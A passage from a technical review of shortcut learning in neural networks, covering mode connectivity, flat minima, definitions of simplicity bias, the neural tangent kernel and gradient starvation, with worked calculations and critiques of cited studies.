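Two solutions can both be global minima even when there is a barrier on the straight line between them. For example, the function $(u^2+v^2-1)^2$ is zero at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ but equals 1 halfway between them. It is also zero everywhere else on the unit circle, so the two points are joined by a curved path along which the function stays at zero.

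A barrier also does not prove that two networks compute different functions. For example, a two-unit network can compute the score $2.94s$ with one unit that responds to positive $s$, another that responds to negative $s$, and weights of equal size in both. Swapping the units does not change the function, but halfway between the original and swapped networks, all the weights are zero and the loss is 0.693, compared with 0.199 at both ends. Researchers therefore often try to match up the units of two networks before interpolating.

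Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for barriers between text classifiers. All the classifiers started from BERT, a language model already trained on general text, and for each task the runs differed only in their random seed. The MNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One shortcut is to answer yes whenever the two sentences contain the same words, which fails for "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". A challenge set called HANS contains many such pairs. The QQP task is to recognise duplicate questions, and its challenge set, PAWS-QQP, also rearranges words.

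The models fell into two clusters on each of these tasks, with low barriers within clusters and higher ones between them. Juneja and colleagues grouped the models by the largest barrier along any segment of the line between each pair, which they measured on ordinary validation data without challenge examples.

| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary validation accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
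| HANS pairs with the same words, accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, ordinary validation F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| PAWS-QQP, F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |

F1 combines the share of pairs labeled as duplicates that are duplicates with the share of all duplicates detected. The HANS result is the clearest sign that the clusters differ in strategy, though even the larger cluster does worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The QQP result is weaker because the gap on the challenge set is small and the clusters correspond more closely to ordinary validation scores than to challenge scores.

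Juneja and colleagues also followed the QQP models during training. Some shortcut-reliant models near the edge of their cluster drifted towards the other cluster, while those near the centre moved further in. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the basins are distinct local minima that trap training. This is hard to accept in the strict sense, because they report in their appendix that they easily found curved paths from shortcut-reliant MNLI models to better ones along which the ordinary loss stayed almost constant. So the shortcut-reliant models are not enclosed by high loss on all sides. Gradient descent does not follow such a path because the loss hardly slopes along it.

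RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, produced no clear clusters and did better on HANS. With BERT, training the final layer alone before training the rest greatly reduced the barriers.

Networks in the same basin can behave differently. In experiments from 2022 that appear as a chapter of *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Yunis and colleagues found regions of low loss spanned by several trained networks. The networks at the corners of a region were all accurate, but few of their correct predictions were common to all of them.

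### Different features, connected solutions

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) trained some networks on CIFAR-10 images with a small added box whose position indicated the class, and others on images without the box. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave the loss of both unaffected. Moving the box to random positions greatly worsened the performance of the networks trained with it but didn't affect the others, so the two kinds were mechanistically dissimilar.

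Lubana and colleagues found a loss barrier along straight lines between networks that use the box and networks that use the object, even after matching up their units. They found no barrier along quadratic curves, which bend towards a third set of weights trained to keep the loss low along the curve. They also argue from earlier theorems that some continuous low-loss path must exist if the networks are sufficiently overparameterised. The two kinds of network can thus belong to one connected region of low-loss solutions.

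Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a barrier between two networks remains after allowing for symmetries, such as reordered units, the networks rely on different features. They prove this only for a simplified one-hidden-layer model. The converse is false, because networks that rely on different features can have no barrier between them. In the first calculation, the weights add up to 10 everywhere on the line from $(10,0)$ to $(0,10)$, so the loss never changes, although one end uses only the shortcut and the other only the core feature. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions for linear models. In practice it is also hard to rule out that a better matching of units would have removed a barrier.

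Their most useful result concerns fine-tuning, which means training an existing network further on new data. They took networks trained with the box in 60% of the images and fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without it, comparing ordinary fine-tuning with their own method, connectivity-based fine-tuning.

| Test images | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, connectivity-based |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
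| Box at the position for the class | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box at a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, picture replaced | 83.4% | 8.75% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks still based their predictions on the box whenever it was present. This can happen without a barrier. In a linear classifier, if the shortcut input is zero in every fine-tuning example, the gradient on its weight is also zero, so the weight does not change. Deep networks are more complicated, but the loss on images without a box still cannot directly penalise reliance on the box. Fine-tuning with a large learning rate did remove the reliance, and a barrier then separated the new weights from the old ones.

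Connectivity-based fine-tuning adds two terms to the loss. One encourages a barrier between the new weights and the old ones. The other pulls together the average internal features of each class with and without the box, so the method needs images of both kinds. Lubana and colleagues found that both terms were necessary, so moving across a barrier does not by itself determine which feature a network gives up. The method worked less well on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. With the box in 90% of the original training images, accuracy was still 46.0% when only the box matched the class.

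Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) report low-loss paths for a diffusion model that generates flower images and a small model that matches images with captions. They connected only one pair of independently trained networks for each model, and some layers did not exactly reach the endpoint of the path. They consider the older view of isolated basins incomplete because it relied on low-dimensional slices of a very high-dimensional space.

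### Flat minima and shortcuts

A minimum is flat if the loss changes little when the weights move, and sharp if it rises steeply. Adnan and colleagues found that the loss was surprisingly flat near a shortcut solution, although many researchers have associated flat minima with good generalisation, which might suggest that shortcut solutions are sharp. They trained a network to tell odd from even handwritten digits, with a white patch in the corner of every even training image, and examined the loss along the line from the initial to the final weights. Without the patch, training ended in a valley. The result covers a single line through the weights on one simple dataset, so it does not establish that shortcut solutions are usually flatter.

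The argument for flat minima is weak when a correlation breaks. According to *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023), the usual intuition depends on the test loss having the same shape as the training loss but shifted sideways, so that a small shift raises the loss only a little at a flat minimum but a lot at a sharp one. A broken correlation changes the loss in a different way. In the first calculation, the solutions $(10,0)$ and $(0,10)$ have identical curvature, about 0.000045 along each weight, so flatness cannot distinguish them. On test data where the shortcut is right only half the time, however, the average loss is about 5 for the shortcut solution and 0.000045 for the core one.

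Flatness does not reliably predict generalisation, even when the data do not change. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) proves that flatness implies generalisation in some settings with two-layer ReLU networks, and identifies others where some of the flattest solutions do not generalise. The measure is also partly arbitrary, because doubling a ReLU unit's input weights and halving its output weight changes the curvature but not the function. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) recounts an earlier proof that such rescaling can make a flat minimum arbitrarily sharp. It also argues that sharper minima may simply reflect more complex functions.

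SGD is not always biased toward flat minima, either. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) analyses an exactly solvable model in which SGD is biased toward the flattest solution when label uncertainty is equal in all directions, but not in general. Among the MNLI models of Juneja and colleagues, sharpness predicted reliance on word overlap poorly, while a model's cluster predicted it much better.

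## What makes a feature easy for a network to learn

When several solutions fit the training data about equally well, local minima can't explain which one training reaches. The usual explanation is that networks tend to learn simple features. This explains little unless "simple" is defined independently of what networks tend to learn, and researchers define it in at least four ways. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that "feature" has no general, rigorous definition either. Earlier experiments therefore used partly artificial datasets, where features are easier to define.

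### Four definitions of simplicity

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's complexity by the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. If all positive examples have values between 0.1 and 1 and all negative examples have values between −1 and −0.1, one piece is enough. In a $k$-slab feature, the two classes occupy $k$ alternating intervals, and the classifier needs $k-1$ pieces.

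A second definition applies when every input is $+1$ or $-1$. Any function of such inputs can be written as a weighted sum of products of those inputs, and the function's degree is the number of inputs in the longest product. A feature that copies one input has degree 1, the XOR of two inputs has degree 2, and the parity of ten inputs has degree 10.

The third definition is frequency, which is how rapidly a function's output changes as its input changes. The fourth uses the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel, which depend on the network and the data as well as on the feature.

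| Definition | Simple example | Complex example | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces | One threshold | Five alternating slabs | The network relies on the feature that needs fewest pieces |
| Boolean degree | A copy of one input | The XOR of two inputs | The network learns low degrees first |
| Frequency | A slow wave | A fast wave | The network fits slow variation first |
| Kernel eigenvalue | A pattern with a large eigenvalue | A pattern with a small one | The error shrinks faster along the first pattern |

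### The neural tangent kernel

A training step that corrects a network's output on one example also changes its outputs on others. The neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), measures this side effect. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$ it is the inner product of two gradients:

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_w f_w(x)\cdot\nabla_w f_w(x').$$

A small gradient step on $x'$ alone changes the output at $x$ in proportion to the kernel $K(x,x')$. If two photographs with the same background have a large kernel value, learning the label of one pushes the output on the other in the same direction.

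For $n$ training examples, the kernel values form an $n\times n$ matrix. Each of its eigenvectors is a pattern of outputs across the examples, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ measures how strongly training acts on that pattern. In a very wide network the kernel stays almost constant during training. If the loss is the squared error, training then corrects each pattern independently of the others. Lim and colleagues give the resulting rule for the error $e_i$ that remains along eigenvector $i$ after training for a time $t$:

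$$e_i(t)=e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,e_i(0).$$

Suppose the shortcut and the core feature lie along separate eigenvectors and the shortcut's eigenvalue is ten times larger. When 1% of the shortcut's error is left, $\eta\lambda t$ is $\ln 100\approx 4.61$ for the shortcut and 0.461 for the core feature, so $e^{-0.461}\approx 63\%$ of the core feature's error remains. Reducing the core feature's error to 1% takes ten times as much training as it did for the shortcut.

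This delay does not require bad local minima. According to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024), training a sufficiently wide network approximates a kernel method, which is a convex problem, so every local minimum is global. Gradient descent can still learn the solution much faster in some directions than in others.

The kernel definition can give a different result from the first two. In the logistic regression that learned a shortcut because the shortcut's input was three times as large as the core feature's, each feature needed only one linear piece. But if the two features varied independently, the shortcut's eigenvalue would be nine times the core feature's.

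The rule also has limits. The kernels of ordinary networks change during training. Two features that both predict the label are correlated with each other, so they don't lie along separate eigenvectors, and learning one can slow the learning of the other. If they agree on every training example, they form the same pattern, and the rule for the training error doesn't distinguish them.

### Low frequencies first

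In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network to fit a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the slower waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. They call this spectral bias. When they randomly disturbed the weights of a trained network, its fit to the slow waves degraded less than its fit to the fast ones, which suggests that fitting fast waves requires more precisely tuned weights.

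*On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) describes the bias in terms of eigenfunctions, of which sine waves are a special case. This brings the frequency definition close to the kernel one. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives that, for shallow and very wide networks, learning time grows with the square of the frequency. A wave of frequency 50 would then take 100 times as long to learn as one of frequency 5. The paper also shows that ease depends on the architecture, because two-layer networks without bias terms cannot represent functions with odd frequencies, including some low ones, but with bias terms they learn odd frequencies about as fast as even ones.

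In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found spectral bias in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changes that improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to raise the frequencies of the learned functions overall but lower them near the examples of each class.

### Digits stacked on photographs

Shah and colleagues tested how strong the preference for simple features is by building datasets in which several features each predict the label perfectly. In the image version, every picture has a handwritten MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph, one above the other. A zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck, so a network can predict the label from either half.

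They then measured reliance on each half by shuffling only that half among the test images. Four standard image networks, including a ResNet-50, relied entirely on the digit, and randomising the photographs had no effect on their predictions. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy at telling the cars from the trucks without the digits.

The slab experiments link this result to the number of pieces. Networks relied on a single linear feature and ignored 249 more complex ones. When the simplest feature was a 5-slab, they ignored the 7-slabs, so the bias toward simpler features also holds among nonlinear ones. When the simplest feature was removed, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy. Shah and colleagues also proved that, in a network with one hidden layer, a few training steps can produce a nearly perfect classifier while the weights on a 3-slab feature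 stay close to their random starting values. This holds even if the linear feature separates the classes by a much smaller distance than the slab does.

The preference can also reduce accuracy on data from the training distribution. In another experiment, the linear feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while every 7-slab feature could give 100%. The networks still relied on the linear feature and scored 94.0% to 94.9% on test data. Their training accuracy was 98.4% to 99.9%, so they had memorised most of the examples that the linear feature could not classify. Tuning the learning rate and other settings did not help.

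The slab experiments support the definition better than the image experiment does. Shah and colleagues could count the pieces for each slab, but they treated the digits as the simpler half by analogy. The digits also differ from the photographs in contrast and variety, and either difference could make them easier to learn.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, gave a five-layer network 32 binary inputs. Half of the inputs carried a feature that a linear rule could detect, and the other half carried an XOR feature. The network relied more on the linear feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the XOR feature matched 90% of the time. This agrees with the prediction from Boolean degree, though the experiment compares only degrees 1 and 2 and uses just 256 training examples.

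Hermann and Lampinen also found a way to predict the preference before training. They fed inputs to a network with random weights and checked how well a linear classifier could recover each feature from the network's internal activations. Training favoured the feature that was easier to recover from the untrained network, both in this task and in tests with images.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated the two influences. A feature's predictivity is how often it indicates the correct label. If feature $i$ has the value $z_i$, this is

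$$\rho_i=\Pr\big(y=\mathrm{sign}(z_i)\big).$$

A feature's availability is how easily a network can extract it. Defining availability by which feature a network ends up using would be circular, so researchers directly varied two properties of the input, the size of the feature's signal and the number of random nonlinear layers the feature passes through before it reaches the network.

The two features were correlated within each class, so even the best possible classifier would make some use of the shortcut. The study therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did. When the shortcut's signal was strong enough, networks relied more on it than on a more predictive core feature. Depth and nonlinear units increased the bias toward the shortcut, and linear networks showed little of it.

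The same happened with images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square, each with a colour that predicted the label, and made the circle larger to serve as the shortcut. A ResNet-18 relied more on the circle's colour even when it was less predictive than the square's. On Waterbirds, they kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. The background influenced the network much more than it would influence an optimal classifier. Making the bird larger, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds against the wrong background.

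Their theory describes the trade-off between the two properties. Let $a_i$ be the size of feature $i$'s signal and $\mu_i$ the distance of each class average from zero, which rises with predictivity. In their approximation of a wide two-layer ReLU network, the prediction is more sensitive to the shortcut when

$$a_s\mu_s>a_c\mu_c.$$

A 90% predictive core feature has $\mu = 1.28$ and an 85% predictive shortcut has $\mu = 1.04$, so a shortcut signal about 1.24 times as large would be enough. The derivation gives the direction of the bias but not its size, because the difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative. It also assumes that the examples of each class lie close together.

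Hermann and colleagues prove in the same way that linear networks have no bias towards available features, but this result is weaker than it sounds. In their approximation, a linear network has only one eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue. Rescaling a feature therefore only multiplies the whole prediction by a constant, which does not affect their measure, so the measured bias must be zero. The logistic regression with the enlarged shortcut input is also linear, but it has such a bias because both of its features fit the data perfectly. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, the classes overlap, so the best linear classifier is unique and its predictions do not depend on the scale of the inputs.

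### Less predictive but more available

Lim and colleagues do find a bias in linear networks. They model the training data as clusters with some spread around their centres, and the largest clusters contain the examples that have the shortcut. If the centres are at right angles to each other and each cluster has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the eigenvalue for a cluster with centre $\mu_k$ and a share $\pi_k$ of the data is

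$$\lambda_k=\sigma^2+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2.$$

If two clusters hold 95% and 5% of the data and their centres are at distance 1 from the origin, a variance of 0.01 gives eigenvalues of 0.96 and 0.06, a ratio of 16 to 1. With a variance of 1, the ratio is less than 2 to 1. A shortcut can therefore be easy to learn because it is common, even if it is no simpler in form than the core feature.

To apply the idea to real images, Lim and colleagues define the availability of a set of labels $g$ as its alignment with the kernel:

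$$A(K,g)=\frac{g^\top K g}{\|g\|^2\,\|K\|_F},$$

where $\|K\|_F$ is the overall size of the kernel matrix. The value is high when the labels lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. They compared the true labels with "shortcut labels" in a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. They report that the shortcut labels were less predictive but more available on both datasets.

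The Waterbirds result is weak evidence for this. Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels by hand after seeing which label the network gave to most test images in each group, so the comparison is partly circular. On Waterbirds, these labels differ from the true ones only for waterbirds on land, which would make up only about six of the 500 random training images used to measure availability. The difference in availability was 0.0153 with a stated uncertainty of 0.045, so it could easily be due to chance, unless the second number is a misprint.

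A simpler experiment supports them better. They added a patch to MNIST digits as a shortcut, and the shortcut's availability rose as they enlarged the patch from one pixel to a seven-by-seven square. They acknowledge that their theory covers linear networks, that part of it assumes infinite width, and that their measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

### Texture against shape

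With photographs, it is harder to say in advance which feature is simple. Hermann and Lampinen cite earlier findings that networks trained on ImageNet classify objects mainly by texture, whereas people rely on shape. Hermann and colleagues suggest that such a network might therefore misclassify a hairless cat as an elephant, because both have wrinkled skin.

Shape can be a simpler feature than texture, as Hermann and Lampinen found with artificial images. They drew ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours and trained two kinds of network on images in which two of these properties predicted the label perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Colour was also the easiest feature for a linear classifier to recover from untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture.

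The preference also changes with training and with the image. Hermann and Lampinen cite work in which data augmentation made ImageNet networks rely less on texture. Hermann and colleagues describe an experiment with images that showed the shape of one class while the texture of another filled the whole picture, including the background. Pretrained networks classified by shape more often as the experimenters faded the background.

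None of the four definitions gives a fixed ranking here. There is no obvious way to count the linear pieces that separate cats from elephants, and Boolean degree does not apply to photographs. Frequency can be confusing because a fine texture has a high frequency across the image, but a network's output can still change slowly as the texture changes. Kernel eigenvalues depend on the data, so they can change when the images do, but they must be measured for each network and dataset.

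Availability fits these results better than a general preference for texture, because a texture that covers more of the picture provides a larger signal. But availability may not fully explain why networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture. As Hermann and Lampinen point out, how well texture and shape predict the labels isn't controlled in ImageNet, so networks might rely on texture partly because it is more predictive.

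### When the bias helps

A preference for simple functions may also help explain why networks generalise at all. Large networks can fit random labels, so their capacity alone does not stop them from memorising. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* concludes that if a low-frequency function fits the data, a network will learn it instead of overfitting with a high-frequency one. When Rahaman and colleagues added high-frequency noise to the labels of MNIST digits, the network came close to the true labels before it fitted the noise, so stopping training early gave a better result.

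In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked when a bias other than simplicity would work better. They used an outer training loop to redesign the activation function, which turns each unit's input into its output, to improve accuracy on validation data. For image classification, the new functions barely improved on ReLU, and those that started from ReLU ended up close to GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use. The gains were larger when the network predicted a digit's value as a number instead of choosing a class. On 16 tabular datasets, learned activation functions closed the gap between plain networks and decision trees. They also helped a network learn one modular addition task about ten times faster.

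Teney and colleagues also tested shortcuts, using collages of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. A ReLU network relied on the digits and did no better than chance when only the photographs were informative. One learned activation function shifted the network towards the photographs and another towards the digits. They take this as evidence that the bias comes from the architecture and that SGD doesn't inevitably produce it. However, finding the activation function that favours photographs required validation images on which the digits were uninformative. With enough training, the networks also went back to relying mainly on the simpler features.

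A bias towards simplicity can cause harm even when there is no obvious shortcut. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), Bell and Sagun attribute performance gaps between groups to how complex each group is for the model, even when the data are balanced. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) describes the bias towards low frequencies as an obstacle for networks that solve differential equations, because the solutions can contain a wide range of frequencies.

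A stronger simplicity bias can sometimes help when the data change, though. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted the bias in CLIP models, which match images with captions, and then fine-tuned them. They measured the bias by how sensitive a model was to coarse image content compared with fine detail. Models with a stronger bias did better on images from outside the training distribution, while models with a weaker bias were more resistant to adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly to cause an error. The first result seems to contradict Shah and colleagues, who blame the bias for failures on changed data. Both can be right, because a preference for simple features helps when the core feature is simpler than the shortcut and hurts when the shortcut is simpler.

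## How a feature learned first slows the learning of others

A network that learns an easy feature first learns the remaining features more slowly, because the training signal for all of them comes from the same errors. Once the shortcut has removed most of those errors, the remaining signal is weak and increases the weight on the core feature only slowly. This slowdown can happen even when nothing blocks the path to a better solution.

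### Where the training signal goes

With the logistic loss, an example affects the gradient in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. In the earlier calculation, a shortcut that agreed with the label on 95% of examples cut the core feature's gradient from 0.5 to 0.095. For a shortcut that agrees on any share $q$, training goes as follows:

1. At the start every score is zero, so the wrong label has probability 0.5 on each example and the core feature's gradient has size 0.5.
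2. The weight on the shortcut grows first. The probability of the wrong label falls towards $1-q$ on majority examples and rises towards $q$ on minority examples.
3. When the shortcut alone can do no better, the majority examples together contribute $q(1-q)$ to the core feature's gradient. The minority examples contribute the same amount, although there are far fewer of them.
4. The gradient now has size $2q(1-q)$, which is $4q(1-q)$ times its starting value.

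In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) derive the same factor for a two-layer network in which one part has learned the shortcut and the rest still outputs values near zero.

| Majority share $q$ | Core gradient left | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 96% | 1.04 times |
| 80% | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 36% | 2.8 times |
| 95% | 19% | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 4% | 25 times |

The last column assumes that learning time is inversely proportional to the gradient, which is only a rough guide.

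### Gradient starvation and spectral decoupling

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect. It suggested that starvation might help explain why networks generalise, because a network that learns mostly from frequent features ignores the peculiarities of individual examples. But the network also fails to learn features that are rare but very informative. The paper's exact solutions cover only the case where each class contains a single point.

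In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and a different optimiser did not change this.

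Their formal analysis assumes a very wide network, whose scores are approximately linear in its weights. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix that holds the gradient of the score for each training example, and $Y$ the diagonal matrix of labels. The singular value decomposition $Y\Phi=USV^\top$ splits the training data into features. The singular value $s_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, and the entry $u_{ij}$ measures how much of it example $i$ contains. The network's response to the feature is

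$$z_j=\sum_i u_{ij}\,y_i f(x_i).$$

Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0,$$

where the star marks the best solution for the logistic loss with weight decay. In other words, making feature 1 stronger leaves the fully trained network with a weaker response to feature 2. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens with two features if feature 1 is the stronger one and the examples mix the two slightly. The derivation approximates the training equations for weak weight decay and a small amount of mixing. Its features are also mathematical directions that need not correspond to anything a person would name, such as a bird or its background.

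Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the scores:

$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i f(x_i)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i f(x_i)^2.$$

Without the penalty, raising the score of an example that is already correct always lowers the loss a little. With $\lambda=0.01$, the best score for an example is about 3.4, and a higher score increases the sum of the loss and the penalty. In the linear approximation, the equation for each example's remaining error no longer involves the other examples, which removes the coupling that caused the starvation.

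Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on coloured MNIST digits, where the task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are wrong. The colour agrees with the label on 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% test accuracy and spectral decoupling 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. On coloured images without digits, both networks were right only 9.4% of the time, which shows that the network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned the colour. But its predictions from colour were less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour.

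This is not a clean test of starvation, because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so even the best classifier for the training data would rely more on colour. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned all the methods on the test conditions, and they warn that the result shows only that the penalty can influence which features a network learns.

In the CelebA experiment, the task was to recognise blond hair, and blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The experiment used a variant that pulls the scores towards a target value, with the target and penalty strength tuned separately for each class. The separate targets can also shift the balance between the two hair colours, so decoupling may not explain the whole gain.

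Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate their argument with a chess book in which a red arrow marks every best move. A network could learn to follow the arrows, even though the book contains everything it needs to learn chess. However, spectral decoupling does not always recover the neglected feature when the shortcut is this reliable. In the earlier logistic regression, the shortcut input was three times as large as the core input, and both features always matched the label. The spectral decoupling penalty depends only on the score there, so it changes the gradients of both weights by the same factor, and the shortcut still contributes nine times as much as the core feature.

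### Parities and staircases

Qiu and colleagues varied the complexity of the shortcut and the strength of the correlation separately. Their inputs are strings of $+1$s and $-1$s, in which one set of positions determines the core feature, another set determines the shortcut, and the rest are noise. In the parity dataset, each feature is the product of all the values in its set. In the staircase dataset, each feature depends on whether a sum such as

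$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots$$

is negative. A network can learn a staircase one term at a time, because each product adds only one input to the previous one. A parity offers no such intermediate steps, and the time to learn it grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Researchers trained two-layer networks with 100 hidden units on a constant supply of new examples and counted the epochs until the correlation between prediction and core feature reached 0.95 on balanced data, which corresponds to 97.5% accuracy. Simpler shortcuts delayed learning of the core feature more, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused a considerable delay.

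For parities, the advantage of the shortcut is already present in the first gradient. If the shortcut has degree $s$, the core feature has degree $k$ and there are $n$ inputs in total, the shortcut's initial signal exceeds the core feature's by a factor of roughly

$$(2q-1)\,n^{(k-s)/2}.$$

Each reduction of the shortcut's degree by two therefore multiplies its advantage by about $n$.

The strength of the correlation had little effect on learning time up to a majority share of about 80%, after which learning time rose sharply. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because the shortcut's initial signal exceeds the core feature's only when the correlation is strong enough, and because units that have learned a strong shortcut are hard to retrain. The first reason works best when the features are almost equally complex, since a much simpler shortcut has the larger signal even at shares barely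 above 50%. The factor $4q(1-q)$ may also explain part of the pattern, because it falls slowly at first and then steeply. Even at a share of 99%, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

On the parity datasets, the networks learned the shortcut in an early burst and the core feature much later, while on the staircase datasets they learned parts of both at the same time, without first learning only the shortcut.

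### Three phases of training on the XOR task

LaBonte and Muthukumar follow the whole course of training for the case where the core feature is an XOR and the shortcut is a single input. The network has two layers of weights and trains on new examples at every step. With $d$ inputs, learning rate $\eta$ and initial weights of size $\theta$, training has three phases:

| Phase | Steps, up to a constant | Main change |
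|---|---|---|
| Ia | $\sqrt{\log d/d}\,/\eta$ | Each unit's shortcut weight takes the same sign as its output weight |
| Ib | $\log\log d\,/\eta$ | The shortcut weights grow exponentially |
| II | $\left(\frac{\log d}{\log\log d}+\log\frac1\theta\right)/\eta$ | Growth of the shortcut weights slows, and the XOR weights barely grow |

During the short phase Ib, the XOR weights grow at a similar exponential rate, but the shortcut starts ahead by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions on typical examples depend only on the shortcut. In phase II, most majority examples have little error left. The main term in the growth of the XOR weights contains a factor of $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, where $\bar\gamma$ is the average size of the shortcut's score, so this term shrinks exponentially as the score rises.

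The main theorem is that, with high probability, accuracy at the end of these phases is at least $1-d^{-C}$ on the majority group and at most $d^{-C}$ on the minority group, for some constant $C$. As the number of inputs $d$ grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0. Without the shortcut, a similar network could learn the XOR in about the same number of steps.

The theorem requires the minority share to shrink faster than $1/\log d$ as the number of inputs, $d$, grows. This value is about 0.14 for a thousand inputs and 0.07 for a million. The condition only describes what happens as $d$ becomes very large, so these numbers are not cut-offs for real datasets. The theorem gives the accuracies after a particular number of steps. It does not establish what happens if training continues, although LaBonte and Muthukumar write that the shortcut inevitably dominates.

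Their results for a constant minority share suggest the opposite. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, the shortcut weights first grew and then shrank, and several units began to learn the XOR around step 500 if the minority share was large enough. Once the shortcut's score exceeds $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the network is more confident than the correlation justifies, and errors on minority examples push the shortcut weights back down.

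LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a simplified model with a single unit. After the shortcut weight has settled, the XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate

$$R=2q(1-q)\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If the XOR weight is 0.001 at that point, their formula gives the following times for the XOR weight to overtake the shortcut weight. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Minority share | Growth rate $R$ | Time to overtake |
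|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 18 |
| 5% | 0.28 | 27 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 571 |

The core feature always overtakes the shortcut in this model, but the time this takes grows without limit as the share of minority examples approaches zero. This agrees with the parity experiments, where networks still learned the core feature when only 1% of examples belonged to the minority groups. LaBonte and Muthukumar have not proved the result for a full network, and their theory covers only one shortcut and one core feature.

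### Finding minority examples early in training

If a network learns the shortcut first, its early outputs should reveal which examples lack it. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, proved this for a wide two-layer network trained with the squared loss. In their model, each input is the sum of a core vector $v_c$, a shortcut vector $v_s$ and noise. Early in training, the contributions of the two features to the output grow in proportion to

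$$\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}\quad\text{and}\quad\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of examples in class $c$, $n_{c,s}$ is the number of those that have the shortcut, and $n_{c',s}$ is the number of examples in the other class that have it.

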